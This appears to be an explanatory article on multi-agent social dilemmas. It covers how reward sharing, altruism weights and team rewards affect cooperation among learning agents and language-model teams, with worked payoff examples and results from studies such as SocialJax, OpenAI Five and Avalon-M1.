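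Training on different rewards lets agents find such behavior, but it makes the labels "cooperator" and "defector" less clear. In the Clean Up diagram of Willis and colleagues, both kinds of agent tend to clean, and the cooperators typically just start at a lower level of pollution. Mixed groups can also be unfamiliar to the agents. In SocialJax, the cooperators were trained on a common reward and the defectors on individual rewards, so the mixtures in the test were new to both. In Commons Harvest, the cooperators tended to keep holding back while a defector stripped the patches. Agents with practice in mixed groups might have adapted, in which case the diagram exaggerates how badly a cooperator does among defectors.

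In OpenSocialJax, one model, GPT-6-Luna, played all five agents, and only one paragraph of the prompt differed between kinds of agent. This reduces the risk that one kind is simply more skilled. However, in Clean Up the cooperators' paragraph also mentioned spending time on work that helps everyone, which suggests what to do as well as what to care about. A bigger problem is that each diagram averages over only three combinations of the hidden rules, too few to show that every combination produces a dilemma. The rules allow more than 57 million combinations in the first world and 60 million in the second.

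SocialJax and OpenSocialJax both found greed in Clean Up, because a free rider earned more than a cleaner when enough others cleaned. OpenSocialJax found no fear there, because a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group of defectors.

The results for Commons Harvest conflict. Willis and colleagues and OpenSocialJax found that defecting gives a higher payoff no matter how many others cooperate, so there is both greed and fear. SocialJax found only fear, because an agent does better by cooperating when all the others cooperate. That would make Commons Harvest a kind of stag hunt, in which reassurance that others will cooperate might be enough to sustain cooperation. The studies used different maps, growth rates and policies, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

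### SocialJax as a test suite

SocialJax applies the check to nine worlds, most of them from Melting Pot, an earlier collection of multi-agent worlds. It uses JAX, a programming library that lets a graphics processor run thousands of copies of a world at once. Training is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's standard software. A billion steps of Coins, a simple world, take less than three hours, compared with about 150 hours for the faster of two Melting Pot setups. The speed is useful because making a new diagram usually requires training new agents.

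The measured incentives did not always match what the rules suggest. SocialJax also sorts its worlds by the classical game they resemble. It lists a mining game as a stag hunt, but the diagram mainly shows greed. It lists its version of the mushroom game as chicken, which has greed without fear, but the diagram shows fear. It lists Coins as a prisoner's dilemma, but in the diagram an agent with a cooperative partner does better by cooperating.

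The Coins result is odd because an agent with a cooperative partner should be able to score higher by defecting. Two agents collect coins of two colors, and each coin earns its collector one point. When an agent takes a coin of its partner's color, the partner also loses two points. A defector could therefore collect everything a cooperator would, plus some of the partner's coins for an extra point each. If defecting still scored lower, the likely reason is that the selfishly trained agents were worse at collecting coins. A Schelling diagram compares the policies that researchers obtained, which may be far from the best selfish or cooperative ones.

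### Why Externality Mushrooms failed the check

Willis and colleagues also trained agents to pursue a mix of their own and the others' rewards, to estimate how much reward sharing each world needs before agents cooperate. Sharing raised welfare in Clean Up and Commons Harvest but slightly lowered it in Externality Mushrooms. If selfishness had been reducing welfare in Externality Mushrooms, sharing should have raised it.

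The diagram compared two kinds of agent, both trained only for their own reward. The first kind started training alone, and other agents joined one by one. These agents reached the highest welfare, so they served as the cooperators. The second kind started in the full group of five and served as the defectors. Averaged over 225 episodes, group welfare was highest with four cooperators and one defector, so the world failed the requirement that each additional cooperator raise welfare.

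That alone would not rule out a conflict, since a real commons can also do best with less than total restraint. Stronger evidence against a conflict is that agents generally scored higher by cooperating, because of the growth rule. Eating green instead of red gives an agent 0.6 fewer points at first, but it makes more green mushrooms grow. The agent gets 0.4 points for each of these that another agent eats, so two are enough to make up the loss. Red mushrooms also multiply, but they give points only to the agent that eats them.

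Agents that started in groups of five did not discover this. Their learning algorithm adjusts behavior according to the rewards that follow it, and it had trouble connecting a meal with points that arrived many steps later, when another agent ate. These agents ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. Each could have earned more by switching to the cooperative policy, so the outcome was not a Nash equilibrium, although it looked like a selfish equilibrium.

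Starting alone made it easier for agents to learn to eat green mushrooms. A green mushroom gives its eater 2/n points in a group of n agents, which is 2 points for a single agent, 1 in a pair and 0.4 in a group of five. The agents learned to eat green mushrooms when the reward was clearly higher than for red ones, and as the group grew they kept eating enough of them to benefit from the regrowth.

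The mushroom game in SocialJax has somewhat different rules. For example, eating an orange mushroom takes 0.2 points from every agent, and an agent cannot move for 10 to 20 steps after eating a red, green or blue one. Sharing rewards raised the mean return from 232 to 415. The increase could reflect a real conflict or the same learning problem. Sharing lowers the immediate value of a red mushroom to its eater and leaves the value of a green one unchanged, so the better choice becomes easier to learn. Training selfish agents in gradually growing groups would help distinguish these explanations.

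### Checking the dilemma with human players

Researchers can't set a human player's policy, so they have to infer cooperation from behavior. McKee and colleagues had 120 people play Clean Up in groups of five. To suit human reaction times, they more than doubled the maximum growth rate of apples and let waste cover 60 percent of the river before growth stopped. Because of these changes, earlier checks on learning agents no longer applied.

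Two regression lines were fitted to the number of apples players ate, excluding the fines they could impose on each other. Within a group, a player who cleaned for one step more than the group's average ate 0.97 fewer apples than the average. But groups that cleaned more also ate more, with 3.69 more apples per player for each additional step of average cleaning.

The four-player public goods game has the same pattern. Everyone receives an equal share of the pool, so payoffs within a group differ only by what each player gave, and the slope within groups is exactly −1. The slope between groups is +0.6. However, this pattern does not prove that there is a dilemma. With a multiplier of 5, even a selfish player would do better by contributing, but the slope within groups would still be −1 because free riders would earn more than contributors in their group.

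Combining the two slopes gives a better estimate of how many apples a player loses by cleaning. If one player in a group of five cleans for one more step, the group's average rises by a fifth of a step, which is associated with 3.69/5 = 0.74 more apples for each player. The player who cleans also moves four fifths of a step further above the average, which is associated with 0.97 × 4/5 = 0.78 fewer apples for that player. The net loss is only 0.04 apples. (For the public goods game, the same calculation gives the correct loss of 0.6.) The estimate is rough because the slopes are correlations, and skilled groups may both clean and eat more. But a net loss near zero could mean that a player gains apples by cleaning in some circumstances and loses many in others.

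The Schelling diagram for the same players supports this. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues counted a player as a cooperator in an episode if they cleaned for at least 76 steps, a cutoff that a statistical procedure chose to separate low from high contributors. Players ate these numbers of apples on average:

| Other four players | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| None cooperate | 150.0 | 109.6 |
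| All cooperate | 372.2 | 465.5 |

In the human version of Clean Up, cooperators ate about 40 more apples than defectors when nobody else cooperated, but defectors ate about 93 more when everyone else did. Players chose how much to clean, so differences in skill may explain part of both gaps. Taken at face value, the gaps indicate greed (an incentive to defect when others cooperate) without fear (an incentive to defect when others defect), which makes this a game of chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

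## How much weight must agents give to others' payoffs before they cooperate?

In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, contributing a token lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6 and raises each other player's by 0.4, or 1.2 in total. If a player values each token that others gain at a fraction w of its own, contributing is worthwhile when 1.2 × w is more than 0.6, so w must be above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so any w above one third is enough.

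Researchers rarely write the weight this way. They use several other notations, and the threshold for the same player looks very different in each.

### Three notations for the same weight

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose a contract they call reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of what it earns and splits the rest equally among the others, so that it ends up with

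s × own payoff + (1 − s) × average payoff of the others

If each player in the four-player game keeps a share s of its earnings and passes the rest to the others, contributing a token reduces what a player keeps by 0.6 × s and increases what it receives by 0.4 × (1 − s). The net change is 0.4 − s, so contributing increases the player's total if s is below 0.4. At s = 0.3, for example, a player who free rides on three full contributors keeps 13.2 of its 44 tokens and receives 16.8 from the others, which gives it 30, compared with 32 if it had contributed. At s = 0.5, free riding would give it 34, still more than the 32 from contributing.

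The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest share of their own payoffs agents can keep while all still prefer to cooperate. In a public goods game of this kind, it equals m, the marginal per capita return.

The second notation leaves the payoffs where they are and changes what the player cares about. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of group welfare to each player's payoff:

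own payoff + λ × group welfare

Contributing a token lowers the player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises group welfare by 0.6, so the player contributes if λ, the weight on group welfare, is above 1. Apt and Schäfer define a game's selfishness level as the smallest λ at which some outcome that is best for the group is also a Nash equilibrium. They calculate it using the appeal factor, which is a player's gain from deviating from the best outcome divided by the group's loss. In the public goods game this is (1 − m)/(r − 1), the same ratio that puts temptation and risk on a common scale.

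The third notation is the social value orientation, an angle θ that sets the balance between a player's own payoff and the average payoff of the others:

cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × average payoff of the others

The angle θ describes how a player weighs the others' average payoff against its own. At 0° it cares only about its own payoff, and at 90° only about the others'. Each token a player contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.6 and raises the others' average by 0.4. The player therefore contributes if tan θ, the weight on the others' payoff divided by the weight on its own, is above 1.5, which means an angle above 56.3°.

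All three thresholds are equivalent to w = 1/2. At s = 0.4, each of the other players receives a share of 0.2, half of what the earner keeps. At λ = 1, a player counts its own payoff twice, once directly and once as part of group welfare, and everyone else's payoff once. At 56.3°, the average payoff of the three other players counts one and a half times as much as the player's own, so each of their payoffs counts half as much. Apt and Schäfer prove a similar equivalence for four earlier mathematical models of altruism.

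As λ grows without limit, w approaches 1, or equal weight for everyone, which corresponds to s = 1/n (0.25 with four players). This limit is the team reward, under which every agent receives the same amount. A smaller s, or an angle above 71.6°, would mean that a player gives each of the others more weight than itself, which no positive λ produces.

Reward exchange also differs from the other two because it requires the other players to take part. A player with λ above 1 contributes even if the others are selfish, in which case it ends with 8 tokens and each of them ends with 28. Under reward exchange, even a selfish player contributes, but only because the others have agreed to pass on part of what they earn.

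### Why 45 degrees is not enough

At an angle of 45°, a player gives equal weight to its own payoff and the average of the others' payoffs, because the sine and cosine are the same. With three other players, each of them therefore counts only a third as much as the player does. Weighting every person equally takes an angle of 71.6°. If contributing a token lowers the player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the others' average by 0.4, a player at 45° keeps the token.

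With only two players, 45° means equal weight on both players' payoffs, which is enough to make cooperation the better choice in any game where cooperating always raises the total. In a larger public goods game, 45° is enough only if m is above one half. The threshold also depends on whether the formula weighs the player's own payoff against the average of the others' payoffs or their sum. In the four-player game, using the sum lowers the threshold from 56.3° to 26.6°, so 45° becomes more than enough.

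The choice of notation also affects whether larger groups seem to need more altruism:

| Players (n) | Multiplier (r) | w above | s below | λ above | θ above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 56.3° |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 14.0° |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 1.33 | 76.0° |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 83.7° |
| 16 | 6.4 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 56.3° |

If the multiplier stays at 1.6 while the group grows from 4 to 16, the share s that agents can keep falls by three quarters, but the weight w on each other person rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. Most of the fall in s comes from having more people to share with. If m instead stays at 0.4 as the group grows, s and θ don't change, but w drops from 0.5 to 0.1 because each token now helps fifteen other people. This fits Isaac and colleagues' finding that large groups did better at the same m.

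Splitting shared earnings equally among the other players can also waste much of what agents give up. Willis and colleagues describe a ring of players in which each can either take 1 point for itself or give 3 points to a fixed neighbor. With ten players and an equal split, each agent can keep at most a quarter of its earnings for cooperation to be worthwhile, because most of what it shares goes to players whose choices don't affect its earnings. If each agent instead gives its whole share to the player who can help it, it can keep up to three quarters, regardless of the ring's size.

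Deciding which partners deserve a share of an agent's reward is harder when nobody knows the game's structure in advance. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) built learning agents that estimate how much each partner's latest action helped them, compared with what they expected from that partner. The agents give more of their reward to partners who helped more and nothing to those who did harm. In simulations of a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma, they learned to cooperate more than half the time, but not always.

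### Is one good equilibrium enough?

The selfishness level and the self-interest level agree on the public goods game, but Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level requires only that the best outcome for the group be an equilibrium, while the self-interest level of Willis and colleagues requires cooperation to be the better choice whatever the others do.

The selfishness level and s\* differ in the stag hunt. The selfishness level is zero because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so hunters who trust each other need no altruism. Hunters who don't trust each other need a fair amount. If a hunter's partner deserts, the hunter gets 0 by staying and 1 by deserting too, while the partner gets 3 if the hunter stays and 1 if both desert. Staying is then the better choice only if the hunter has enough of a stake in the partner's payoff. Under reward exchange, the hunter has to receive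 at least a third of that payoff, so s\* is two thirds. In the other notation, λ has to be above 1.

At the other extreme, Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level of a simple commons is infinite. Each herder takes a fraction of a pasture and earns that fraction multiplied by the fraction that nobody uses. With two herders, the total payoff is highest when each takes 0.25. If one takes 0.26 instead, it gains 0.0024 and the group loses only 0.0001, so λ would have to be at least 24 to prevent this. Preventing an increase to 0.251 would require a λ of at least 249. Smaller increases require an even larger λ, so no finite λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium.

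Caring about others still helps in this game. Two selfish herders take a third each and still collect 89 percent of the highest possible total, but with λ = 1 they take two sevenths each and collect 98 percent. The value is infinite because it requires the exact optimum in a game where players can make arbitrarily small changes.

In some games, no weight shared by all players can settle who should cooperate and who should defect. In a three-player example from Willis and colleagues, the group earns 7 points if exactly two players cooperate and only 6 if all three do. If each player keeps three fifths of its payoff and splits the rest between the other two, every arrangement with one defector is an equilibrium. The defector ends with 3 points and the others with 2 each, so each player would prefer to be the defector, but if all three defect, they get nothing. Sharing payoffs gives the players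 a reason to want the best group outcome, but they still need a way to choose the defector.

### Disliking inequality

People may also care about how their payoff compares with other people's. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this in 1999, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents. It subtracts two penalties from a player's payoff:

own payoff − α × average amount behind − β × average amount ahead

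Each average includes all the other players, counting zero for any player to whom it doesn't apply. The first penalty resembles envy, and the second resembles guilt.

Suppose all four players contribute everything and one of them considers holding back a token. That player would gain 0.6 and each of the others would lose 0.4, putting it one token ahead of everyone else, for which the penalty is β. If every player's β is at least 0.6, nobody gains by holding back, so full contribution is an equilibrium. In general, β has to be at least 1 − m, the amount a player loses by contributing a token.

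Contributing nothing is still an equilibrium. A lone contributor loses 0.6 and also falls one token behind the others, so envy raises the loss from that first token to 0.6 + α. Any level of contribution is an equilibrium as long as everyone gives the same amount. Guilt therefore turns the public goods game into something like a stag hunt, in which the result depends on what players expect of each other. A λ above 1 has a stronger effect because it makes contributing the better choice whatever players expect.

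One player who feels little guilt can end cooperation in the whole group. If the fourth player free rides, a contributor who holds back a token gains 0.6 but moves a token ahead of the two other contributors, which lowers utility by 2β/3. Holding back also narrows the gap to the free rider by a token, which raises utility by α/3. The contributor therefore keeps giving only if β is at least 0.9 + α/2. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is usually larger than β, and in that case β would have to be above 1.8. But anyone with a β above 1 who was ahead of everybody else would throw tokens away just to reduce the lead, and it is hard to believe that many people would do this.

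Envy can still help if players have a way to act on it. Hughes and colleagues gave agents in Clean Up and Commons Harvest a beam that fines others. In Commons Harvest, envy raised the group's return much more than guilt did, even when only one agent in five had it, because envious agents fined those who took too much. In Clean Up, guilt increased cooperation and envy did not. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β isn't comparable with the 0.6 above because the simulation applies the penalty at every step to a running total of recent rewards, which counts a single apple many times.

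### What happens when agents score by their lead

A designer might instead reward each agent for doing better than the others, as a league table does. Suppose an agent maximizes its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. Contributing a token lowers the first by 1 − m and raises the second by m, so the lead shrinks by

(1 − m) + m = 1

The pool pays every player the same amount, so a player can get ahead only by contributing less than the others. If a player scores by its lead, each token it contributes lowers its score by exactly 1, whether the pool multiplies contributions by 1.6 or by 100. With four players and a multiplier of 5, even a selfish player gains by contributing, but a player who scores by its lead still contributes nothing.

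When players are scored by their lead over the others, their scores always add up to zero, so they have no common interest in those scores. This can undermine cooperation even in the stag hunt, where mutual trust is enough under ordinary payoffs because nobody gains by deserting a loyal partner. Scored by lead, a hunter whose partner stays gets 0 for staying and 3 for deserting, while a hunter whose partner deserts gets −3 for staying and 0 for deserting. Deserting is therefore the dominant strategy.

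### Estimating the weight in simulated worlds

In a world like Clean Up, m can't be determined from the rules alone, so Willis and colleagues estimate s\* by training agents. They start with agents that have learned to pursue only their own reward in a full group. They then lower s in steps, training for 9,000 more episodes at each step, and estimate s\* as the largest s at which group welfare is not statistically worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish agents makes the test demanding, since the new incentives have to change habits the group has already formed.

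With seven agents and five training runs for each world, the average collective rewards on either side of the threshold were:

| World | Estimate of s\* | Reward just above the threshold | Reward at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 295 (s = 0.33) | 540 (s = 0.29) |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 4,173 (s = 0.29) | 4,613 (s = 0.25) |

With seven agents, an s of 0.33 means that an agent values its own apple three times as much as one that goes to any other agent. The ratio is two and a half to one at 0.29 and two to one at 0.25, the same as the threshold in the four-player public goods game. So agents in these worlds could remain fairly self-centered and still do as well as a team, whose shared reward would put s at 0.14.

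In a recording of Clean Up made after training with reward exchange, one agent cleans the river full time. It eats no apples and gets its reward from a share of what the others earn by eating them.

The evidence for the Commons Harvest estimate is much stronger than for the Clean Up estimate. In Commons Harvest, the reward nearly doubles from one step to the next, and the runs at s = 0.29 all end up close together. In Clean Up, the reward rises by about a tenth, with a p-value of 0.06, which passes the cutoff of 0.1 that Willis and colleagues had set. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would have been one step higher, 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. Five runs per world are too few to rank the two games reliably.

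Whether agents learn to cooperate also depends on their starting point. When Willis and colleagues began with agents that had never met another agent, and so had not learned to act selfishly in a group, the agents learned to cooperate even with an s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. The highest welfare measured was also below the highest possible, since in Commons Harvest seven agents never collected as much as a single agent did alone, even with a team reward. The estimates therefore describe how much sharing one learning algorithm needs to escape a selfish outcome, which may be more than the incentives alone would require.

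### When caring about others makes things worse

More altruism can make the group worse off in congestion games, where players choose among resources, such as roads, that get slower as more people use them.

Suppose two drivers can each take road P or road Q. Either road takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 minutes if both do. The first driver lives next to Q and needs a 15-minute detour to reach P. The second lives next to P and needs a 15-minute detour to reach Q. Each driver spends 10 minutes if both take the road next to their own home, and 25 minutes if both take the distant one.

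Selfish drivers leave the bad arrangement. The first driver saves 5 minutes by switching to Q, but with two cars on Q, the second driver's trip takes 10 minutes longer. The second driver then switches to P, and both now spend 10 minutes. But a driver who counts the other's minutes more than half as much as their own won't make the first switch, because the 10 minutes it adds to the other's trip outweigh the 5 it saves. Two such drivers can therefore stay on the wrong roads indefinitely.

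Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, also attribute the effect to altruistic players accepting more situations as stable. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For congestion games in which delays rise linearly with the number of users, its largest possible value rises from 2.5 with selfish players to 2.8 at λ = 1 and 3 when players care only about the total cost.

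These are worst cases over all such games. Apt and Schäfer show that if the best outcome for the group is an equilibrium at some λ, it remains one at every higher λ. The equilibria that altruism adds can be better or worse. For the best equilibrium, Chen and colleagues derive a bound that improves with altruism.

The worst case also improves when each player is a negligible part of the traffic and everyone is equally altruistic. If only some drivers are altruistic, congestion can be worse than if none were, according to *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024). The paper finds that altruism does help in road networks formed by joining roads end to end or side by side.

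Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) use λ to describe language-model agents in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They reply that congestion games of this kind are not social dilemmas, because no action in them is always the cooperative one. In the two-driver example, the first driver's move to Q raises the total time from 50 minutes to 55 if the second driver is on Q, but lowers it from 55 to 20 if the second driver is on P. This reversal can't happen in a social dilemma where cooperating always raises group welfare, and enough weight on others there makes cooperation the better choice for everyone.

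Given this reply, the thresholds still hold, but in fewer cases. Many group tasks are more like the roads example than the public goods game, because which actions help depends on what the others are doing.

In the roads example, the drivers do worse than they could because each considers only their own next move. Changing roads together would save them 30 minutes in total. In *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, Ferguson and Paccagnan (2024) let groups of altruistic players change their choices jointly to study how much of the inefficiency comes from players moving individually.

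Another remedy is to announce a good plan. In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, Bilò and Vinci have each player weigh its own delay against the delay it would cause others if they were following the plan. If the plan is optimal and the two delays get equal weight, every equilibrium is optimal. With such a plan, the first driver no longer counts the delay that moving to Q would cause the other car, because the plan puts that car on P. Moving to Q saves the first driver 5 minutes and clears P for the other driver.

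## Does paying every agent the group's reward solve the problem?

A team reward gives every agent the same amount, which depends only on the group's result. In the four-player public goods game, a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 and raises the group's total payoff by 0.6. If the players split the total equally, each of them, including the giver, gains 0.15. An agent then gains from an action exactly when the group does, so if cooperating always raises the total, a team reward removes the dilemma.

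Even with a team reward, a bad equilibrium can survive if cooperating doesn't always raise the total. In the version of the game where the pool pays out only if all four players contribute, a lone contributor lowers the total from 80 tokens to 60, so players who expect no one else to contribute keep their tokens.

Guo and colleagues' SocialJax paper describes two further problems for agents that have to learn what to do. The credit assignment problem is that an agent can't easily tell which of its actions contributed to a shared reward. The lazy agent problem is that an agent that does nothing gets the same reward as those that did the work. Unlike an ordinary free rider, who gains by holding back, a lazy agent under a team reward loses along with everyone else whenever its help would have been useful. It may stay lazy anyway, because its reward looks much the same whether it helps or not.

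### How one agent's effect gets lost in the noise

Suppose each agent in a group helps with probability one half, and each one that helps adds one point to the group's score. Every agent receives the score as its reward and has to learn from the score whether helping increases it.

| Agents | Effect of one agent's help | Typical variation caused by the others | Attempts needed to detect the effect |
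|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 101 | 1 | 5 | 400 |

The third column is the standard deviation of the other agents' combined contribution. The last column is the number of attempts needed for the effect to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. This number is four times the number of other agents. Rewarding each agent with the average score instead of the total doesn't help, since it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

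Partial sharing makes it easier for an agent to detect the value of some of its actions. Suppose seven agents share their rewards, and the point goes to the agent that acts, as when it picks an apple. With a team reward, an agent needs 24 attempts to detect the value of its own action. If it keeps a quarter of its reward and receives an eighth of each other agent's, it needs only six attempts. The improvement doesn't extend to actions that benefit only others, such as cleaning the river in Clean Up.

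### Evidence for sharing less than everything

Willis and colleagues included a team reward in the runs that began with agents trained alone. In both Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the best results came from training at the self-interest level, the largest share agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger individual incentive makes credit easier to assign and agents less likely to be lazy, but they did not test this explanation. The advantage may also be small. In their other runs, which lowered the share s step by step, the mean reward in Clean Up was 4,613 at 0.25 and 4,313 at 0.18, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

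The difference in SocialJax's version of Clean Up was much larger. Guo and colleagues varied w, the weight on each other agent's reward, from 0 (own reward only) to 1 (a team reward). The mean returns in five of their nine worlds were:

| World | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, closed map | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
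| Harvest, partnership map | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest w that gave at least 95 percent of the best return. Partial sharing was enough on two of the Harvest maps, while the open map needed a team reward. They attribute this to the layout. The closed and partnership maps divide the apples between rooms that agents can guard, but on the open map anyone can reach every apple, which makes restraint harder. However, the evidence for a real difference between the maps is weak, because at w = 0.75 the open map's return of 393 missed the cutoff of 399 by much less than the standard deviation across runs, which was 21.

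The case for full sharing is clearer in Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when one agent gives it to another. Reducing w from 1 (full sharing) to 0.75 cut the return by a third. Keeping some individual reward makes learning easier but brings back some of the temptation to defect, so the better choice depends on which effect is larger.

OpenAI's researchers had already dealt with this trade-off in OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 with a team of five heroes and beat the world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a weight called "team spirit", written τ, that sets each hero's reward:

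(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × average reward of the five heroes

At τ = 0.5, a hero keeps 60 percent of its own reward and receives 10 percent of each teammate's. The researchers ultimately wanted full sharing (τ = 1) because they cared about the success of the whole team. But they found that a lower τ early in training reduced noise and gave heroes clearer rewards for learning to fight.

### A language-model team with a lazy member

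*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a lazy agent in a team of only two, trained with ReMA, an earlier method in which a planner and a solver take turns on a math problem. One language model plays both roles with different prompts, and the only reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

After training, the solver often returned blanks or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers hid one turn from the model and checked how much its predictions for the next turn changed. The solver's influence fell toward zero during training, while the planner's grew. On one set of problems, the trained pair's accuracy was 74.4 percent, slightly below the untrained pair's 75.0 percent. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy only to 75.6 percent.

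Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns. Suppose two dialogues reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn of the short dialogue then gets twice the weight. Dialogues with blank or copied replies tended to be short early in training, so successful ones got extra reinforcement. (Zhang and colleagues say that the formula also penalizes short failures less, but dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger.)

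Dr. MAMR, the proposed remedy, drops the division, gives each turn credit for its influence on the next one, and lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again. Over seven math benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.4 percent with Dr. MAMR, 55.1 percent when trained as a single agent, and 52.0 percent with ReMA. On OlympiadBench, Dr. MAMR scored 52.3 percent. Restoring the division lowered that to 47.9 percent, and removing the credit for influence lowered it to 45.3 percent.

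Fixing the formula was not enough, and individual credit helped. But influence is only a rough measure of usefulness, since a misleading turn can also strongly affect the next one.

### Avalon-M1: one reward for up to nine agents

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger team without estimating what each agent contributed. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All of them run on the same 120-billion-parameter model. Training adds up the rewards the whole organization earns in one attempt at a task and compares the total with those of other attempts at the same task. If the total is above average, training reinforces everything every agent wrote in that attempt, including any useless parts.

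Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. The agents also didn't become lazy in any obvious way. The share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent to nearly 60, and the share with at least one review of a teammate's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. However, the reward also penalized organizations for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed, which discouraged a collapse into a single working agent.

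The organization's advantage over a single agent was mainly speed. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole organization recovered about four fifths of the organization's gain, but the organization reached similar scores about three times sooner. Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent with the same amount of computing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning to work as a team.

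### Paying for the best result, the sum or the average

When each agent produces its own answer, "the group's reward" can mean several things. Suppose three agents are looking for an exit that is behind one of three doors, with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Each agent can search one door and scores a point if it finds the exit. The expected rewards are:

| Plan | Sum | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
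| All search the likeliest door | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each searches a different door | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

All three agents should search the same door if the team reward is the sum or average of their individual results, but they should split up if it is the best individual result.

The sum and the average of the agents' rewards favor the same choices when the team's size is fixed, but can favor different choices when the team can grow. Suppose three agents each have an independent 50 percent chance of solving a problem, and a fourth with a 40 percent chance could join. Adding the fourth agent raises the expected sum from 1.5 to 1.9 and the chance that at least one agent succeeds from 87.5 to 92.5 percent, but it lowers the expected average from 0.5 to 0.475.

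Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, chose the best result for these reasons. A sum, they argue, would make a larger team worth more just for being larger, and an average would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue toward a consensus. Their method trains copies of one small language model that have no assigned roles and decide for themselves when to send messages. If no agent finds the right answer, the whole team gets 0. If at least one does, every agent gets

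1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used

Paying every agent the group's reward can make it best for one agent to do nothing. Suppose each of four agents has a 50 percent chance of success if it uses its whole allowance. If all four work, the expected reward is 0.703. If one stays idle, the team succeeds slightly less often but spends less, and the expected reward rises to 0.711. If each agent's chance is 30 percent instead, all four should work. Willis and colleagues make a similar point about Commons Harvest, where seven agents never did as well as one working alone. With a team reward, six of them would have done better to wait in an empty corner while the seventh harvested alone.

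Jha and colleagues tested their reward on two tasks. In the first, each of four agents received a private number, and at least one of them had to submit the full list in order. Teams succeeded 93 percent of the time with the shared reward, and 13 percent of the time when each agent earned a reward only for submitting a correct list itself. Sending a number helps only the other agents, and under individual rewards many agents eventually stopped sending theirs. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game.

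In the second task, the agents searched a maze for an exit that any of them could find alone, and individual rewards worked about as well as the shared reward. Jha and colleagues say this is because teammates' reports help each agent find the exit for itself. That explains why an agent would read reports but not why it would write them. Another possible reason is that these agents began by imitating demonstrations that included messages, while the agents in the number task did not. Each condition had only one training run, so the comparison is tentative.

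### Is individual credit necessary?

The poor result with individual rewards in the number task is not evidence against individual credit, which rewards an agent for its effect on the team's success rather than for its own success. One such measure is the team's score minus what the score would have been without that agent's action. In the example of random helpers, this difference is exactly one point for an agent that helped, however large the group. In the number task, an agent that sent its number to a teammate who needed it would get credit too. Such credit keeps the agents' interests aligned and removes the noise, but it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise.

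*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for estimating contributions, including SHARP, which does so for each agent, and C3, which does so for single messages. Zhang argues, without a formal proof or a rate, that giving every agent equal credit becomes less informative as teams take more steps. The AI company Moonshot avoided part of the problem with Kimi K2.5. According to Zarov and colleagues, it trained only the agent that coordinates the others and left the helpers unchanged, citing unclear credit and instability.

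Avalon-M1 shows that equal credit can work in teams of up to nine agents on tasks that last more than five hours. This may be partly because each training step used at least 200 groups of 16 attempts, and later up to 900 groups, which averages out much of the noise. Zarov and colleagues still consider these batches small for the problem and doubt that the approach alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

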